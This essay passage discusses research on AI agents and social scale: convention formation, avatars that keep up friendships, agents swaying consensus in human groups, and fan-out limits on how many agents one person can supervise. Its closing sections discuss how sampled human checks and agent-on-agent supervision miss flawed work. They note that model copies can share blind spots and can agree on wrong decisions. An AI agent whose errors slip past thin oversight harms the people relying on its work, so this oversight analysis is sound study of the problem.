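The two numbers measure different things. Dunbar's number counts relationships, and the agents had none, because they had no memory of earlier turns and saw the others only as random names on a list. The study also had no human players, and a person who read that 600 people had chosen "k" and 400 "z" could easily go along with the majority too. De Marzo and colleagues point out that people use institutions to coordinate in large groups. A program that gives every agent a complete list of votes does much the same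 job.

AI agents can adopt a common convention in groups far larger than any person could know, at least when someone gives them the count. These results are more useful for predicting how companies will organize software than how people will live, because they don't suggest that people who own agents will have more friends.

### A friendship kept up by an avatar

An agent might still help its owner keep more friends by seeing some of them on the owner's behalf. Raptis, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar*, propose an avatar that could meet any of a user's contacts, close or distant, in a virtual world and report back. They suggest that this could in theory let people keep more than 150 relationships, but they tested the idea only in computer simulations.

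Their model converts time with a person into time with the avatar in two steps.

1. In an earlier experiment, people rated how strongly they felt the presence of someone real at 4.182 out of 5 when talking to a human and 3.236 when talking to a computer. Raptis and colleagues divide the first by the second and assume that the avatar must talk 1.29 times as long to have the same effect.
2. The owner has to hear what happened, or the friendship would fade. They estimate that this debriefing takes 63 percent as long as the avatar's conversation.

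The paper concentrates on the owner's time. Adding the friend's time changes the picture.

| Minutes spent on one meeting | Owner | Friend | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner attends | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Avatar attends, owner gets a debriefing | 49 | 77 | 126 |

The avatar's owner saves 11 minutes, but the friend spends 17 more. On these assumptions, the avatar shifts the burden of the friendship to the friend and saves no human time overall.

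The owner doesn't gain much either. Raptis and colleagues cap debriefing at 50 minutes a day, or 304 hours a year, because attention runs out. By a rough calculation, the avatar could replace about 374 hours of meetings and save the owner about 70 hours a year. In their model a distant friend takes 8.8 hours a year, so 70 hours would be enough for about eight more, on top of the 130 or so the model starts with. The saving depends heavily on the length of the debriefing. If debriefing took a fifth as long as the conversation, the owner would save about 870 hours. If it took more than 78 percent as long, the owner would do better to go in person.

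In scheduling simulations by Raptis and colleagues, each friend requested contact by set deadlines, and some meetings could not take place on the same day. The avatar cut the penalty for missed dates by about 75 to 95 percent, depending on the number of conflicts. But the model assumes that a friend who wanted to see the owner on a birthday is satisfied with the avatar.

That assumption determines whether a relationship maintained by an AI agent still counts. For the agent's owner, the answer depends on what limits friendship. Raptis and colleagues attribute the limit of 150 relationships to mental effort, but their avatar mainly saves time, and extra time would not raise a limit set by mental effort.

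The rating of 3.236 measures how a conversation felt to the friend, not whether the friendship lasted. Many people probably value a friend's visit partly because the friend gave up an evening for it, which someone who sends an avatar does not do. A proxy might be good enough for distant friends who otherwise exchange only a yearly greeting, but it would save little time there. Close friendships take the most time, but a proxy is least convincing in them. Researchers could test whether avatars sustain friendships by giving them to some pairs of friends and, after a year, asking both people how close they feel and whether they would turn to each other in a crisis.

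### Agents in groups of people

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react when some members of their 24-member group are AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired everyone at random, and both partners described the same abstract shape, a tangram. They then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody had a set vocabulary, so any shared description had to come from the group. The table shows how similar the descriptions were at the end, with 1 meaning identical.

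| Agents in the group of 24 | Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the group agree, larger minorities made agreement harder, and a large majority of agents restored it. A forecaster who knew only the first and last rows would have expected about 0.71 for a group that was one third agents, but the actual figure was 0.53.

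Groups also agreed on different kinds of descriptions when agents made up 12.5 percent of members than when they made up 75 percent. With three agents, the group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and almost nobody compared the shape to an animal or object. The agents started with similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed them less than people did, so people moved toward the agents' descriptions.

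Participants agreed less with the final description as the number of agents grew. When the share of agents was low or moderate, they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought their partner was an AI. At 75 percent that reluctance disappeared, even though satisfaction was at its lowest. This suggests people went along with the majority rather than being persuaded by it. The reluctance at lower shares also counts against the avatar model, since a friend who knows the avatar is software might give its words less weight.

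The exact percentages are unreliable. The group with the smallest share of agents had three agents, and the one with the largest share had six people. This suggests there was only one group at each share, so a single unusual group could have produced a dip or a peak. Chen and colleagues used one family of models, and when they put a weaker version into the one-third condition, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. A better model may therefore disrupt a group more. It is safer to conclude that conventions in mixed groups depend on how many members are agents, and that people can end up using a convention they don't much like.

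### How many agents can one person direct?

Robotics researchers worked on this question before language models existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's independence by how long a person can neglect it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula for the number of robots one person can manage, known as fan-out:

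fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. If an AI agent runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, its user can manage seven such agents, attending to the other six while the first runs. If each agent runs alone for 300 minutes and still needs only 5 minutes of attention, the user can manage 61.

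But an agent that works for five hours produces more to check than one that works for 30 minutes. Suppose each agent needs 2 minutes of instructions plus a tenth of its running time for checking. The 30-minute agent then still needs 5 minutes of a person's time.

| Agent runs alone for | Attention stays at 5 minutes | 2 minutes plus a tenth of running time | Attention grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
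| 30 minutes | 7 agents | 7 agents | 7 agents |
| 300 minutes | 61 agents | 10 agents | 7 agents |
| 3,000 minutes | 601 agents | 10 agents | 7 agents |

In the middle column, fan-out never goes above 11, no matter how long the agents can run. It therefore depends at least as much on how quickly people can check work as on how independent the agents are.

Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* why people manage fewer. A user has to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing, work out the problem and give a command. The first two steps take longer with more robots, so interaction time grows with fan-out. In their simulations, people also interrupted robots that were doing fine, because they did not trust them, and the neglect times the team had measured without users were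 much too long.

Olsen and Wood leave out the "plus one" because they count only the robots that are working. In the example, six of the seven agents are running and one is waiting for its user. The two formulas agree if a robot keeps working while its user attends to it.

The formula also assumes that the person spends all their time supervising. An eight-hour day has room for 96 five-minute checks, whether the person has seven agents or 61. With 61, the person could check each one about one and a half times a day. People are awake for only 15 to 17 hours a day, so even someone who did nothing else could make at most about 200 checks.

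### What workers delegate and how much they check

Few workers seem to be near these limits. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 about ten common tasks, such as analyzing data, reading documents and keeping records. Twenty percent said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7.1 percent of workers.

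AI mostly helps with part of a task while the person does the rest. Only 10 percent of people who design software had AI do all or nearly all of that work, and the share was below 7 percent for each of the other nine tasks in the survey. Someone who works alongside AI in this way has no neglect time to fill with other agents. The survey did not measure how many people supervise several agents at once.

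The survey's closest measure of checking is a question about editing. Workers used 66 percent of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6 percent with no changes. They revised 27 percent more heavily and reworked or redid most of another 5 percent. Editing is a poor measure of the time people spend checking, because a manager who changes almost nothing in a report may have spent half an hour reading it or may not have read it at all.

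Workers said 37 percent of tasks took less time when AI assisted with part of the task, compared with 53 percent when it did most or all of the work. But about one task in six took longer in both cases. If handing over more of the work simply removed human effort, fewer tasks should have taken longer when AI did most or all of the work. Time spent checking AI's output could explain why this didn't happen, but workers may also have done the tasks more thoroughly than before. Humlum and Vestergaard found in Denmark that AI does create some checking work.

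Companies could get around the limit by having agents supervise other agents. One person could direct seven lead agents, each of which directs seven more, for a total of 56 agents with the attention needed to direct seven. This works only if the leads catch the other agents' mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working on code together did worse than one alone. De Marzo told AlphaGalileo, in *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, that groups of agents can also agree completely on a wrong decision, and copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.

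Without reliable leads, the person has to check a sample. If the agents finish 960 pieces of work a day and 5 percent, the share in Epoch AI's survey, are bad enough to redo, a person who checks 96 pieces will find about five of the 48 bad ones, and the other 43 will go out uncaught.
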